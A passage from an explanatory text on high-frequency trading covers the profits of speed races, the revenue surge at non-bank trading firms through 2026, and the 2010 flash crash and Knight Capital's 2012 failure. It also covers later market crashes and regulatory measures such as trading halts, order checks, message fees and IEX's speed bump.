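The earlier example, with nine investors and one price jump a minute, shows how much such changes matter.

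| Change in the market | Half the spread | Prize per minute | Firms it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 cents | 90 cents | 6 |
| Half as many jumps | 5.3 cents | 47 cents | 3 |
| Half as many investors | 18.2 cents | 82 cents | 5 |
| Half as many of both | 10 cents | 45 cents | 3 |

Halving the number of jumps nearly halves the prize and drives out three of the six firms. Halving the number of investors makes much less difference, because the market maker widens the spread to recover its losses from fewer customers. In this model, low volatility hurts the firms far more than low volume. In real markets the two usually move together, so traders who complained about both may have been describing one problem. If the cost of speed doubles to 30 cents in the calm market, the 47-cent prize can't support even two firms.

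Two estimates of the size of the business still conflict. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races on American exchanges were worth about $2.8 billion in 2018, nearly three times what Tabb expected HFT firms to earn from American stocks in 2017. The two years differed, but the race estimate also counts what fast firms took from one another, which cancels out in their combined revenue.

The London data give a rough idea of the size of this effect. The six leading firms took 79% of the value traded in races, but they had also posted 42% of the stale quotes, so their net gain from everybody else was only about 37% of the value. If profits divided in the same way in America, the $2.8 billion of winnings would add only about $1 billion to the leading firms' revenue. That is surprisingly close to Tabb's figure, but partly by luck, because the calculation leaves out what these firms earned in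 spreads from ordinary investors and assumes that London's pattern held in America. Still, it shows that race winnings can total billions of dollars while the industry's revenue is much lower.

HFT firms' profits could have been even lower. If the exchanges' income from selling speed in American shares grew by 10% after 2015, it came to roughly $740 million to $870 million in 2016, compared with Tabb's estimate of $1.1 billion in HFT revenue. Customers who were not competing on speed paid some of that money, but HFT firms also had to pay for staff, radios and towers.

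So the profits from being fastest could persist while most firms got little of them. Eric Pritchett, who ran the electronic trading firm Potamus, described much the same situation in 2017. He told Massa and Chilton that rising costs and low volatility were reducing profits from trades that relied only on speed, but that the winner could still earn a lot and the few remaining firms had a better opportunity.

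### The money returns

In the same article, Richard Johnson, an analyst at Greenwich Associates, said, "It's not going to come back." In 2025, non-bank trading firms took in $114 billion, 45% more than the year before, according to Crisil Coalition Greenwich data in Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). Banks' trading revenue was larger, at $260.7 billion, but grew by only 13%. The trading firms' revenue rose from roughly 34% of the banks' total in 2024 to about 44% in 2025.

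Johnson may still have been right about the business he had in mind. Tabb's figure covers HFT in American stocks, while the $114 billion covers many kinds of trading and investment around the world. The two figures are therefore not enough to tell whether the old speed trades recovered.

Three firms took more than half of the 2025 total. Sen reported their revenue in an April 2026 Reuters article, based partly on confidential documents. Later reports cover the first half of 2026.

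| Trading revenue, in billions of dollars | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | 39.6 | 16.1 | about 39, including early August |
| Hudson River Trading | 12.3 | 6.4 | 11.4 |
| Citadel Securities | 12.2 | about 4.5 | 7.3 |

Two of the 2026 figures are deductions. The first-quarter figure for Citadel Securities is the three firms' combined $27 billion minus the amounts for the other two. The figure for Jane Street is based on its total for the year by mid-August. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) put that total at more than $40 billion, even after a loss of about $15 billion in July. The firm must therefore have earned about $39 billion between April and mid-August, excluding July, which is nearly as much as in all of 2025. Its revenue for all of 2023 was $10.6 billion, according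 to *Jane Street scores US$10.6bil in trading haul* (The Star, 2024).

Profit rose along with revenue. Hudson River made a net profit of $7.4 billion on revenue of $11.4 billion in the second quarter (Hedgeweek, *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue*). Citadel Securities made $3.3 billion on revenue of $7.3 billion (Hedgeweek, *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*).

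Volatile markets helped profits rise. The war in Iran and large swings in AI-related shares kept markets volatile in 2026, and Citadel Securities earned about three times as much in the second quarter as a year earlier. But firms in the same markets had very different results. In the second quarter of 2025, when American tariffs were unsettling prices, revenue at Citadel Securities fell by 8.4%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities' Second-Quarter Trading Revenue Slumps 8.4%* (2025). In the same quarter, Jane Street's revenue more than doubled to $10.1 billion, according to Capital Brief's *Jane Street beats JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs*.

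Virtu is a useful comparison because it stayed closest to the original HFT business. In the second quarter of 2026, its adjusted trading income rose by 26% to $717.9 million, according to Quartr's *Virtu Financial (VIRT) Q2 2026 earnings summary*, while Hudson River's revenue more than quadrupled. Virtu's net income fell by 2.7% because its operating expenses rose by almost 30%, as Chmiel (2026) reports in *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips*. Fast machines and volatile markets were evidently not enough for Virtu to match its rivals' growth.

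### Where the new money came from

Crisil Coalition Greenwich divides the $114 billion into $30.2 billion from market making and $84.3 billion from trading and investing the firms' own capital. Market making grew by 20% and the other category by almost 60%, so about $31 billion of the roughly $36 billion increase came from the firms' own trading and investments. The split is a limited guide to how much profit comes from speed, because the larger category includes both trades that last milliseconds, such as sniping stale quotes, and investments that last years.

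Non-bank firms have expanded in trading with small investors, whose orders a broker can send directly to a market maker instead of to an exchange. Market makers want these orders because small investors seldom know anything the market maker doesn't. In the earlier example of adverse selection, where one trader in ten foresaw a 15-cent move, the market maker only broke even with a three-cent spread. If only one small investor in a hundred is that well informed, the market maker, at the same spread, gains 1.5 cents a share on 99 of them and loses 13.5 cents on the other, for an average profit of 1.35 cents. It can use part of this to offer customers a better price or to pay the broker, and still do well. It doesn't have to race other firms for the order, because the broker has already decided where to send it.

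Jane Street started in 2000 by trading American depositary receipts, which let investors in the United States trade foreign shares, and moved on to exchange-traded funds, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (JRJ, 2026). If a foreign share's home market is closed when its receipt trades in New York, a trader has to estimate what the share is worth, and a good estimate can matter more than being a few microseconds faster. The same is true for a fund of bonds that rarely trade. Sen, writing for Reuters in May 2026, attributes Jane Street's recent gains in market share to pricing tools it built over 25 years.

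Options trading depends more on speed. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price by a certain date. One company's shares can have hundreds of options, and when the share price jumps, a market maker may need to correct its quotes in all of them before anyone trades at the old prices. Trading in American share options rose by 14.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Jakubowski, 2026, *US options volumes rise 14% as Nasdaq market share slips in Q3*). Jane Street earned about $2.3 billion in India in 2024, more than a tenth of its revenue, before the country's regulator accused it of manipulating index options.

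Jane Street's first-quarter revenue benefited from medium-frequency strategies, in which machines hold positions for several minutes to days. Another part of the firm works much like a hedge fund and holds positions for weeks or months. When Jane Street issued new debt in August 2026, it told investors in the debt documents that its strategies were changing to include longer-term bets, according to 金融界.

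**Stakes in other companies.** Jane Street invested early in the AI developer Anthropic and in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Its reported trading revenue for 2025, $39.6 billion, includes gains on long-term investments, so its lead over the banks that year did not come purely from trading. The size of these gains is not public, so it is unclear how much the firm made from trading itself.

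Jane Street's losses in July 2026 showed how large its slower bets had become. The firm lost $15 billion that month, up to $7 billion of it on its stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bet on AI-related shares, according to eFinancialCareers' *What a Jane Street partner said about losing $15bn in July alone*. Jane Street had put $2.5 billion into the fund, and the stake had grown to about $10 billion before the loss. Jane Street says the drop left the stake flat for the year, so the fund must have added a similar amount to the firm's results in the months before. The other $8 billion or so came from positions in AI-related stocks and Asian shares. Much of the loss came from the same group of trades that had done so well in the second quarter, according to an internal memo reported by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn).

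Jane Street's July loss averaged about $650 million per trading day. Losing £2 races by a few microseconds could not produce a loss that large. Virtu's early record of one losing day in more than a thousand came from millions of small, brief positions, but Jane Street had taken a kind of risk that does not average out over more trades.

Jane Street's faster trading was apparently doing well at the same time. Turner Batty, a partner at the firm, wrote in an internal note that the short-horizon business "seems more profitable than ever". He gave no figures and was writing to reassure colleagues about a bad month, but his remark is a reason to doubt that slow bets had simply replaced fast trades.

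**Prediction.** Firms have also invested heavily in machine learning to forecast prices from patterns in past data. Iain Dunning, Hudson River's head of AI, has said the firm will have far more computing capacity next year. Its British companies spent £2.4 million per employee on equipment in 2025, about three times their average pay (McMurray, 2026, *Hudson River Trading paid £820k per head to its UK staff*). The accounts don't show what the equipment is for, but it is probably more for forecasting than for reacting quickly, because a simple rule for winning a race fits on a single chip. How much revenue the forecasts bring in is unknown.

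### Why speed trades could not use the capital

A successful speed trader soon has more money than its trades can use. The most obvious limit is the size of the stale quote. If a slow market maker has left 200 shares on offer at the wrong price, the winner of the race can buy only those 200, however much capital it has. To earn ten times as much, it would have to win ten times as many races, and equally fast firms already compete in most of them.

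Brief holding periods further reduce the capital a firm needs. Suppose a firm buys $500 million of shares a day, spread evenly over a 390-minute trading day, and sells each lot after one minute. At any moment it holds only about $1.3 million of shares. If it kept each lot for five trading days, it would hold $2.5 billion. A real firm needs much more capital than its average position, to cover deposits at clearing houses and losses when something breaks. Even so, several billion dollars of extra capital, which would be essential to the five-day strategy, would be nearly useless to the one-minute strategy.

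Trading costs set another limit. A trader who wants to trade immediately has to pay the spread, and prices seldom move enough in a second or two to cover it. If price changes are independent from one minute to the next, the typical move grows with the square root of time. The typical move over a full trading day is then about 20 times the typical move over one minute, but the spread is no wider. A forecast over a longer period can therefore be much less accurate and still be profitable.

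*Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) estimated the maximum profit from the most aggressive form of HFT by simulating a trader who could see future prices and made only profitable trades. This trader could have made at most $21 billion in a year across all American stocks. Real firms can't see the future, so their potential profit was far lower.

Jane Street alone earned nearly twice that in 2025. The comparison is loose, because the firm trades many other things around the world and markets have grown since 2010. But the estimate for races supports the same conclusion. Latency arbitrage in shares was worth about $4.8 billion worldwide in 2018, or 4% of what non-bank trading firms earned in 2025. Adding futures, options and seven years of growth would raise the figure, but it would have to be many times larger for races to explain most of the new money.

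Firms therefore had to pay out their profits or put them into slower trading. Jane Street, which has taken no money from outside shareholders, uses its own capital and debt to take larger positions and hold them until they pay off. Even Virtu now lists building up its trading capital among its main aims.

### Whether speed was the way in

Speed may have helped firms enter these larger businesses. Fast firms already had connections to hundreds of markets, programs that could manage thousands of positions at once, and records of every price change they had seen, all of which are useful for slower trading. Their early profits may also have supplied the capital for bigger bets. This account fits Hudson River fairly well, since it grew as a high-frequency firm and now spends heavily on forecasting. A market maker in options also needs to be quick to avoid losing money on its own quotes, however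 good its estimates are.

If speed had been enough to get a firm into the slower business, more of the fast firms should have succeeded there. RGM, Chopper and Teza all had fast machines, but none became another Jane Street. Teza did try the slower business, as a hedge fund, but it left HFT because HFT had stopped paying well, so it probably didn't have a fortune to invest. Virtu, which remained one of the leaders in speed, has grown much less than its main rivals.

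Other firms entered the business by means other than speed. Jane Street began with securities that were hard to price. XTX Markets, a London firm that has become one of the largest currency traders, says it competes by predicting prices with machine learning rather than by being fastest, though its computers still react far faster than any person could. Even so, its account is hard to reconcile with the idea that a firm first had to beat its rivals on speed.

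Some of the opportunity had nothing to do with technology. After the financial crisis, regulators restricted the risks that banks could take with their own money, and trading firms took over part of that business. When a bank had to give up a trading desk, its customers became available to other firms, including those without microwave towers to speed up their trading.

The evidence best fits the view that speed was a minimum requirement for automated market makers. They had to be quick enough to keep their quotes from going stale, and they could buy most of the speed they needed from exchanges and network companies. Being first mattered far more in a race for a single quote than in a business where a firm earned its money from its estimates, its customers or positions it had the capital to hold. It is unclear how much of that capital originally came from winning races, and only accounts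 broken down by strategy could settle the question. Outsiders may soon have even less information. According to eFinancialCareers, Jane Street's 2026 refinancing will cost it about $200 million a year more than the debt it replaced, and in return the firm will no longer have to disclose its profits publicly.

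## How fast trading fails

On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital made 45 minutes of unintended trades that lost the firm more than $460 million. Virtu, whose early trading income averaged about $1.5 million a day, would have needed more than 300 trading days to earn that much. In the other famous failure, the crash of May 6, 2010, the trading programs seem to have worked roughly as designed, but the market still broke down.

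### May 6, 2010

A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, spent almost five months investigating the one in May 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of their report, with times down to the second.

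Stocks were already falling because investors feared that Greece would default on its debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 2.5%. Buy orders for the E-mini, the main futures contract on the S&P 500, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion, so a large sale would move the price further than usual.

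At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against further falls. Regulators didn't name the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. Its program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, which the company made with a mix of manual trading and more cautious programs, had taken more than five hours.

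HFT firms and other short-term traders were probably the first buyers. Arbitrage traders also bought futures while selling the matching fund or the shares it held, which spread the fall in prices from Chicago to New York.

| New York time | What happened in the E-mini |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The large sale begins |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls about 3%; HFT firms, which have built up a net 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them |
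| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | HFT firms trade over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain; the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies, then starts to rise |
| About 2:51 | The large sale ends |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it was before the drop |

In the 14 seconds before the pause, the HFT firms added only about 200 contracts to their holdings. They traded about 135 contracts for every one they kept, largely by passing them back and forth among themselves. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato.

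*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), a study of E-mini trading on that day and the three days before, explains how the pause worked. Many traders leave stop orders with an exchange. These turn into orders to sell once the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level. The Chicago exchange's computer stops matching orders for five seconds if it finds that a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini too far, which in 2010 meant more than six index points. Traders can still send, change and cancel orders during the pause, and trading then reopens with an auction.

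A five-second pause is too short for anyone to find out why a market is crashing, but it lets buy orders build up, and the auction then matches them with the sell orders all at once. The price was falling rapidly until the pause and steadied right after it. That timing is persuasive evidence that the pause helped, but this is only one case.

A separate crisis then began in shares at about 2:45, when many market makers' systems paused automatically because prices had moved past preset limits. People had to decide whether to switch the systems back on without knowing whether the prices were errors, whether exchanges would later cancel the trades, or whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. A significant number of firms left the market. Others switched to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only some of their stocks. Firms that normally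 fill small investors' orders themselves began sending most of those orders to the exchanges, where buyers were already disappearing.

Some market makers had to quote prices at all times. A firm that didn't want to trade could comply with a stub quote, such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000. Once the serious buy orders had gone, anyone selling at the best available price sold at the stub price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades after the close.

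These trades were exceptions. More than 98% of the roughly two billion shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. The Dow, which had been down nearly 1,000 points, closed down 348. The E-mini fell little more than 5% in the worst few minutes, although no rule required anyone to quote in it. An obligation to quote evidently does little to support prices if a bid of one cent satisfies it.

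### Selling that speeds itself up

The mutual fund's program sold faster as trading volume rose, on the reasonable assumption that a busier market can absorb more selling. But volume was rising partly because fast firms were reselling the same contracts to each other.

A rough model shows how this can get out of hand. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If the total volume *V* settles down, it does so where

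V = 10,000 + 0.09 × m × V

| Times each contract changes hands | Volume per minute | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 5 | 18,182 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | keeps growing | keep growing |

With ten resales, the program sells about nine times as fast as with one, even though no new buyers want to keep what it sells. Above about eleven, the volume keeps growing. These figures only illustrate how a seller can speed up without anyone deciding that it should. They don't describe May 6, because the real program had a fixed total to sell and the real market was much less regular.

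Market makers withdrew to protect themselves when prices moved past their limits. If one firm stops trading, others can take over, but if many stop at once, the market can be left without buyers. Suppose ten market makers stop at different falls in the price, the first at 2%, the next at 3%, and so on up to 11%. A 5% fall then removes four of them. If all ten have set the limit at 5%, the same fall removes them all, and the next seller gets a stub quote.

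Human dealers have also withdrawn from the market. In the crash of October 1987, many NASDAQ dealers stopped answering their telephones. But dealers who decide individually rarely all leave within the same few seconds.

### The argument over blame

Waddell & Reed said that it had not meant to disrupt the market and that its trades made up about 1% of the day's volume, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The exchange similarly told regulators that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the period, in a reply quoted in Misunderstood Finance (2010).

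Both figures look right. CME Group, the exchange's owner, counted 5.7 million contracts traded that day, about 1.6 million of them between 2:00 and 3:00, so 75,000 is 1.3% of the day's volume and 4.7% of that hour's. But total volume is a poor measure when the same contracts change hands repeatedly. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and those buying to hold bought about 50,000. The program accounted for 35,000 of the 80,000. Without it, these investors would have bought more contracts than they sold, although some of the buyers presumably came in only because the price had dropped.

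The timing of the sales is evidence against blaming the seller alone. By 2:45 the program had sold 35,000 contracts, at about 2,700 a minute. It sold the remaining 40,000 in the next six minutes, at about 6,700 a minute, while the price was rising. The market could absorb the selling at more than twice the earlier pace once buyers returned, so whatever had kept them away at 2:45 matters at least as much as the sale.

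It is also unclear how aggressively the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never sent orders for immediate execution. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half its orders were limit orders and half were market orders. They also suggested that the usual arbitrage between the futures and the New York fund had broken down, which would help explain the lack of buyers.

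In April 2015, five years after the crash, the US Justice Department brought 22 criminal counts against Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. On the day of the crash he had placed about $200 million of orders to sell E-mini contracts, and his software replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The CFTC considered him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between buy and sell orders. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016.

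His orders may well have scared off buyers by making the market look weaker than it was, but he is unlikely to have caused the crash. According to the charges, he had been manipulating the market since 2009, and it didn't collapse on other days. By the authorities' own timeline, he switched off his program at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall.

The evidence on HFT firms is better, because Kirilenko and colleagues could see which account made each trade. They looked for accounts that traded heavily but kept their positions small, and classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. These accounts did about 34% of all trading on the three days before the crash. Their combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, either on those days or on May 6. Even together with the slower market makers, they always held fewer than 6,000. Lasting sellers sold about 30,000 more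 contracts than lasting buyers bought, so the fast firms could not have filled the gap even if they had kept everything they bought.

The researchers then compared changes in these accounts' holdings with changes in price, second by second. The relationship was statistically about the same during the fall as on the previous three days, but it changed for slower market makers.

The fast accounts traded in much the same way on May 6 as on calm days, but their normal trading was rather aggressive. On calm days, they made about 34% of the sales that hit other traders' bids, and 55% of those among the last 100 contracts traded before the best bid dropped. They were good at taking the last bids at a price just before it fell, as a trader sniping stale quotes would do. In a deep market this moves the price by a tick, but when bids are scarce it can help push the price down one tick after another.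 The 2,000 contracts that HFT firms sold between 2:41 and 2:44 on May 6 were few compared with the 75,000-contract sell order, but nearly twice as many as remained in all the buy orders a minute or so later.

The study also can't show whether the fast firms withdrew their own bids, because its data cover trades, not unfilled orders. A firm can keep trading in its usual pattern while offering to buy much less.

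In an earlier version of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that HFT firms did not trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse. The 2017 abstract reports only that the firms' trading pattern did not change. Aldridge, citing the 2017 paper, still writes that HFT firms amplified the crash without triggering it. That seems the fairest reading, since the same trading pattern can do more damage in a thin market, though the published tests don't measure how much.

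On the day the regulators published their report, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there had been "no one culprit". This fits the evidence, because large sales, spoofing and fast firms with small limits had all been present on days without a crash.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's failure began inside the firm, in an order router called SMARS that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault back nine years.

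In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter in the code stopped the router once it had bought or sold everything the customer had asked for. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new NYSE trading program for small investors. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, and Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time. A technician updated only seven of the eight servers. No second person checked the update, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

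The program started on August 1. From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alarms, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders with the reused switch reached the eighth server and activated the old code, which kept sending orders because the counter that should have stopped it was no longer there.

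Senior staff saw almost at once that a huge position was building up, but they couldn't tell where it came from. The router kept trading while technicians looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and the old code then started up on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 per second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning. Its trading also moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, the price changed by more than 10% and Knight did over half the trading. The SEC put the loss at more than $460 million, about 7% of the two positions combined, though some press reports put it at $440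 million.

The Knight account where the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but going over it didn't stop any orders. The main risk screen gave no automatic warnings and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. The screen also fell behind in heavy trading. If the loss grew evenly, it came to about $10 million a minute, and someone who shut down the router after five minutes would have saved Knight about $400 million. A system that freezes itself at preset limits, as Virtu's does, could have acted even sooner.

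Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

Speed affected this failure differently from the 2010 crash. Knight's router could make thousands of wrong trades in the time a person needed to read one e-mail. A broker filling 212 orders by hand might have made a mistake on one or two before somebody noticed. Being a few microseconds slower would have made no difference, because the router wasn't trying to trade ahead of anyone.

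### Crashes since then

Later events had quite different triggers.

| Event | What started it | What amplified it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury bonds, October 15, 2014 | No single cause; weak retail sales figures had come out about an hour earlier | Traders offered much smaller quantities in the order book | Sellers returned within minutes |
| US stock market opening, August 24, 2015 | Heavy selling after a slump in Chinese shares | Few buyers at the opening; trading halts made funds hard to price | Halted shares reopened and buyers returned |
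| European shares, May 2, 2022 | A Citigroup trader in London entered a hugely oversized order | A program sold shares during a British public holiday, when trading was thin | Buyers returned and the trader cancelled the order |
| Cryptocurrencies, October 10, 2025 | President Trump threatened new tariffs on China | Exchanges automatically closed the positions of traders who had borrowed to bet | Forced sales ran down and buyers returned |

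In the Treasury event, bond prices rose sharply and fell back within about 12 minutes, in one of the most heavily traded markets in the world. No large sale or broken program was to blame. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such episodes may have become normal.

In August 2015, the trading halts adopted after 2010 contributed to the disruption. Market makers couldn't price funds reliably while many of the stocks the funds held weren't trading. Some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

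The European crash resembled Knight's, except that a person made the error and a program carried it out. Britain's regulators, who fined Citigroup in 2024, found that a Citigroup trader had meant to sell shares worth $58 million but had created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion, over 3,000 times the intended order, went to a program designed to sell gradually through the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled. Stockholm's main index fell 6.8% in five minutes.

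The cryptocurrency crash of October 2025 was the largest case of forced selling, with exchanges closing more than $19 billion of positions within a day. Exchanges lend customers money to bet with, and automatically close the bet when the customer's deposit no longer covers the losses. Each forced sale lowers the price and can trigger the next. In a smaller crash in June 2017, one multimillion-dollar sale on the exchange GDAX pushed the price of the cryptocurrency ether from about $318 to $224, which set off some 800 stop orders and forced sales. The price briefly reached ten cents. In the 2025 crash, some small coins lost most of their value in minutes and bounced back, but bitcoin recovered only part of its fall, so the episode was partly an ordinary crash caused by real news.

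False news can also cause sudden price swings. On April 7, 2025, a mistaken report that the White House was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs sent American shares up by several percent within minutes, and they fell again after the White House denied it. It's unclear how much of the swing came from programs reading headlines and how much from people reading them.

None of this shows that machines made market breakdowns more common. Gao and Mizrach studied American shares from 1993 to 2011 and found breakdowns in every year, including the years when people still did most of the market-making. Outside the financial crisis, breakdowns became less frequent after the reforms that pushed trading onto computers, and 2010 was not an unusually bad year. There is better evidence that when automated markets fail, they fail before anyone can work out what is happening.

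### Who lost and who gained

On May 6, 2010, many of the worst prices went to small investors with stop orders. The exchanges cancelled their sales only if the price was more than 60% below the price at 2:40 p.m. If a share had been worth $40 at 2:40, the exchanges cancelled a sale at $15 but let a sale at $17 stand, and that seller lost $23 a share.

The rule could also hurt firms that had bought as prices fell. Suppose a firm bought 1,000 of those shares at $15 and resold them at $30, for an apparent $15,000 profit. The exchanges would have cancelled the purchase but not the sale, which was only 25% below the 2:40 price. The firm would then have owed 1,000 shares that cost $40 each to replace, leaving it with a $10,000 loss. WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain* makes the general point that firms buying bargains in a falling market have a good chance of losing those trades afterwards.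 Market makers had the same worry when deciding whether to switch their machines back on, so cancelling the trades compensated some victims but gave firms a reason to stay away next time.

Much of the money Knight lost went to whoever happened to be on the other side of its trades. Fast firms were well placed to notice a buyer that kept overpaying, and some probably profited that morning. But this was a windfall caused by old code left on a server, and no firm could build a business on such mistakes by rivals.

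The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Within days of the loss, a group of investors that included the HFT firm Getco rescued Knight with $400 million in return for most of the company. The SEC's $12 million fine was small compared with the loss.

Getco came closest to turning one of these failures into a lasting advantage. Its merger with Knight brought it a large business with brokers and investors that it could hardly have built quickly by itself. Getco could do this because it had money at the right moment, which had little to do with its speed. The advantage didn't last under Getco's control, because Virtu bought the merged company four years later.

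## How exchanges and regulators changed the race

Within weeks of the crash of May 6, 2010, American exchanges were testing new limits on how far a single stock's price could fall. Rules against crashes and runaway software came fairly quickly because few firms wanted a repeat. The race to be first has been much harder to change, since any rule that removes the reward for being first also takes income from the fastest firms and from the exchanges that sell them speed. Regulators and exchanges have tried halting trading, checking orders, charging for them, delaying them and collecting them into batches, but most of these measures leave that reward unchanged.

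### Stopping trading

American exchanges have had rules for market-wide halts since 1988, the year after the 1987 crash. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 2010 crash was too shallow to trigger a halt under the thresholds of the time, although some shares traded at one cent.

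The SEC and the exchanges therefore added limits for single stocks. Since 2013, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down has set a price band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way for most of the day, so a share that has averaged $40 can't trade below $38. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes and reopens with an auction. Exchanges also banned stub quotes.

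These halts have a mixed record. On August 24, 2015, American exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds, which made it hard to price funds. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide halt took effect on four days. On one of them, March 16, the S&P 500 still closed down 12%. A pause gives buyers time to notice that a price is too low, as it seems to have done in the E-mini in 2010, but it can't do much to stop a price that is falling for good reason.

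A trading halt suspends the speed race because nobody gains by being first into the reopening auction. Halts do not affect the race on ordinary days.

### Checking orders first

Before 2011, some American brokers let fast clients send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. Skipping the checks saved time, which put traders whose orders were checked at a disadvantage in races to trade. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, ended this practice. A broker must now pass every order through automatic controls that reject it if it exceeds a preset credit or capital limit or looks like a mistake. Firms can still compete by making their checks faster.

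The SEC's market access rule was already in force when Knight's router malfunctioned, and Knight became the first firm the SEC punished under it. The rule's weakness is that each firm designs its own controls and sets its own limits. In 2022, Citigroup's controls stopped only part of a mistaken order.

The EU's rules, which have applied since January 2018 as part of MiFID II, go further. Firms that trade by algorithm must test their programs, be able to cancel all their orders at once, and tell their regulator what they are doing. HFT firms need a licence and must keep a record of every order. Kuhle (2022), in *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage*, notes that their time stamps must be accurate to 100 microseconds. A firm that makes markets by algorithm must also sign an agreement with the exchange to keep quoting for a minimum part of the day, but it may stop in exceptional conditions,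 when other traders most need its quotes.

These rules make failures less likely and easier to investigate. They also raise fixed costs, which large firms can bear more easily than new ones.

### Charging for messages and trades

In April 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging brokers for surveillance based on the number of messages they sent, including cancellations. Malinova, Park and Riordan found that message traffic then fell by about 30%, bid-ask spreads widened by about 9%, and small investors who traded immediately did worse. Much of the traffic had come from market makers updating their quotes, which the charge made more expensive.

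The earlier example with six firms helps explain why such a charge doesn't work as intended. Suppose every message in a race costs 3 cents. Each firm sends one message a minute, to snipe or to cancel, so staying in the race costs it 18 cents a minute instead of 15. The 90-cent prize then supports five firms instead of six, but investors pay the same spread. In practice, a market maker, unlike a sniper, also has to send new quotes after every jump and trade, and it widens the spread to recover the extra cost.

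France and Italy tried to target fast traders more directly. Since August 2012, France has taxed firms that cancel or change more than 80% of their orders within half a second, at 0.01% of the value above that threshold. Italy followed in 2013 with a threshold of 60% and a rate of 0.02%. The French tax has raised practically nothing because it exempts market making, as Italy's does, and covers only firms operating in France. France also taxes purchases of shares in its large companies, but only on what a buyer still holds at the end of the day, so firms that sell everything by the close don't pay it.

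A tax on every trade, with no exemptions, would stop some sniping, because nobody would race to earn half a basis point if the tax were five. But investors would pay the tax on their own trades too. Races in London cost them about half a basis point, so a tax of five basis points would cost them about ten times as much as the races do.

### Delaying orders

The best-known speed bump is at IEX, an American exchange. According to Aldridge, it delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. Most of the delay comes from a coil of about 61 kilometres of optical fibre.

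A delay that applies to everyone doesn't change who arrives first. If a quote's owner and five snipers all send their messages through IEX's coil, the owner's chance of winning is still one in six. IEX's delay protects pegged orders, whose prices follow the best prices on other exchanges. IEX's computer receives those prices without the delay, so it can reprice a pegged order before a sniper's message arrives.

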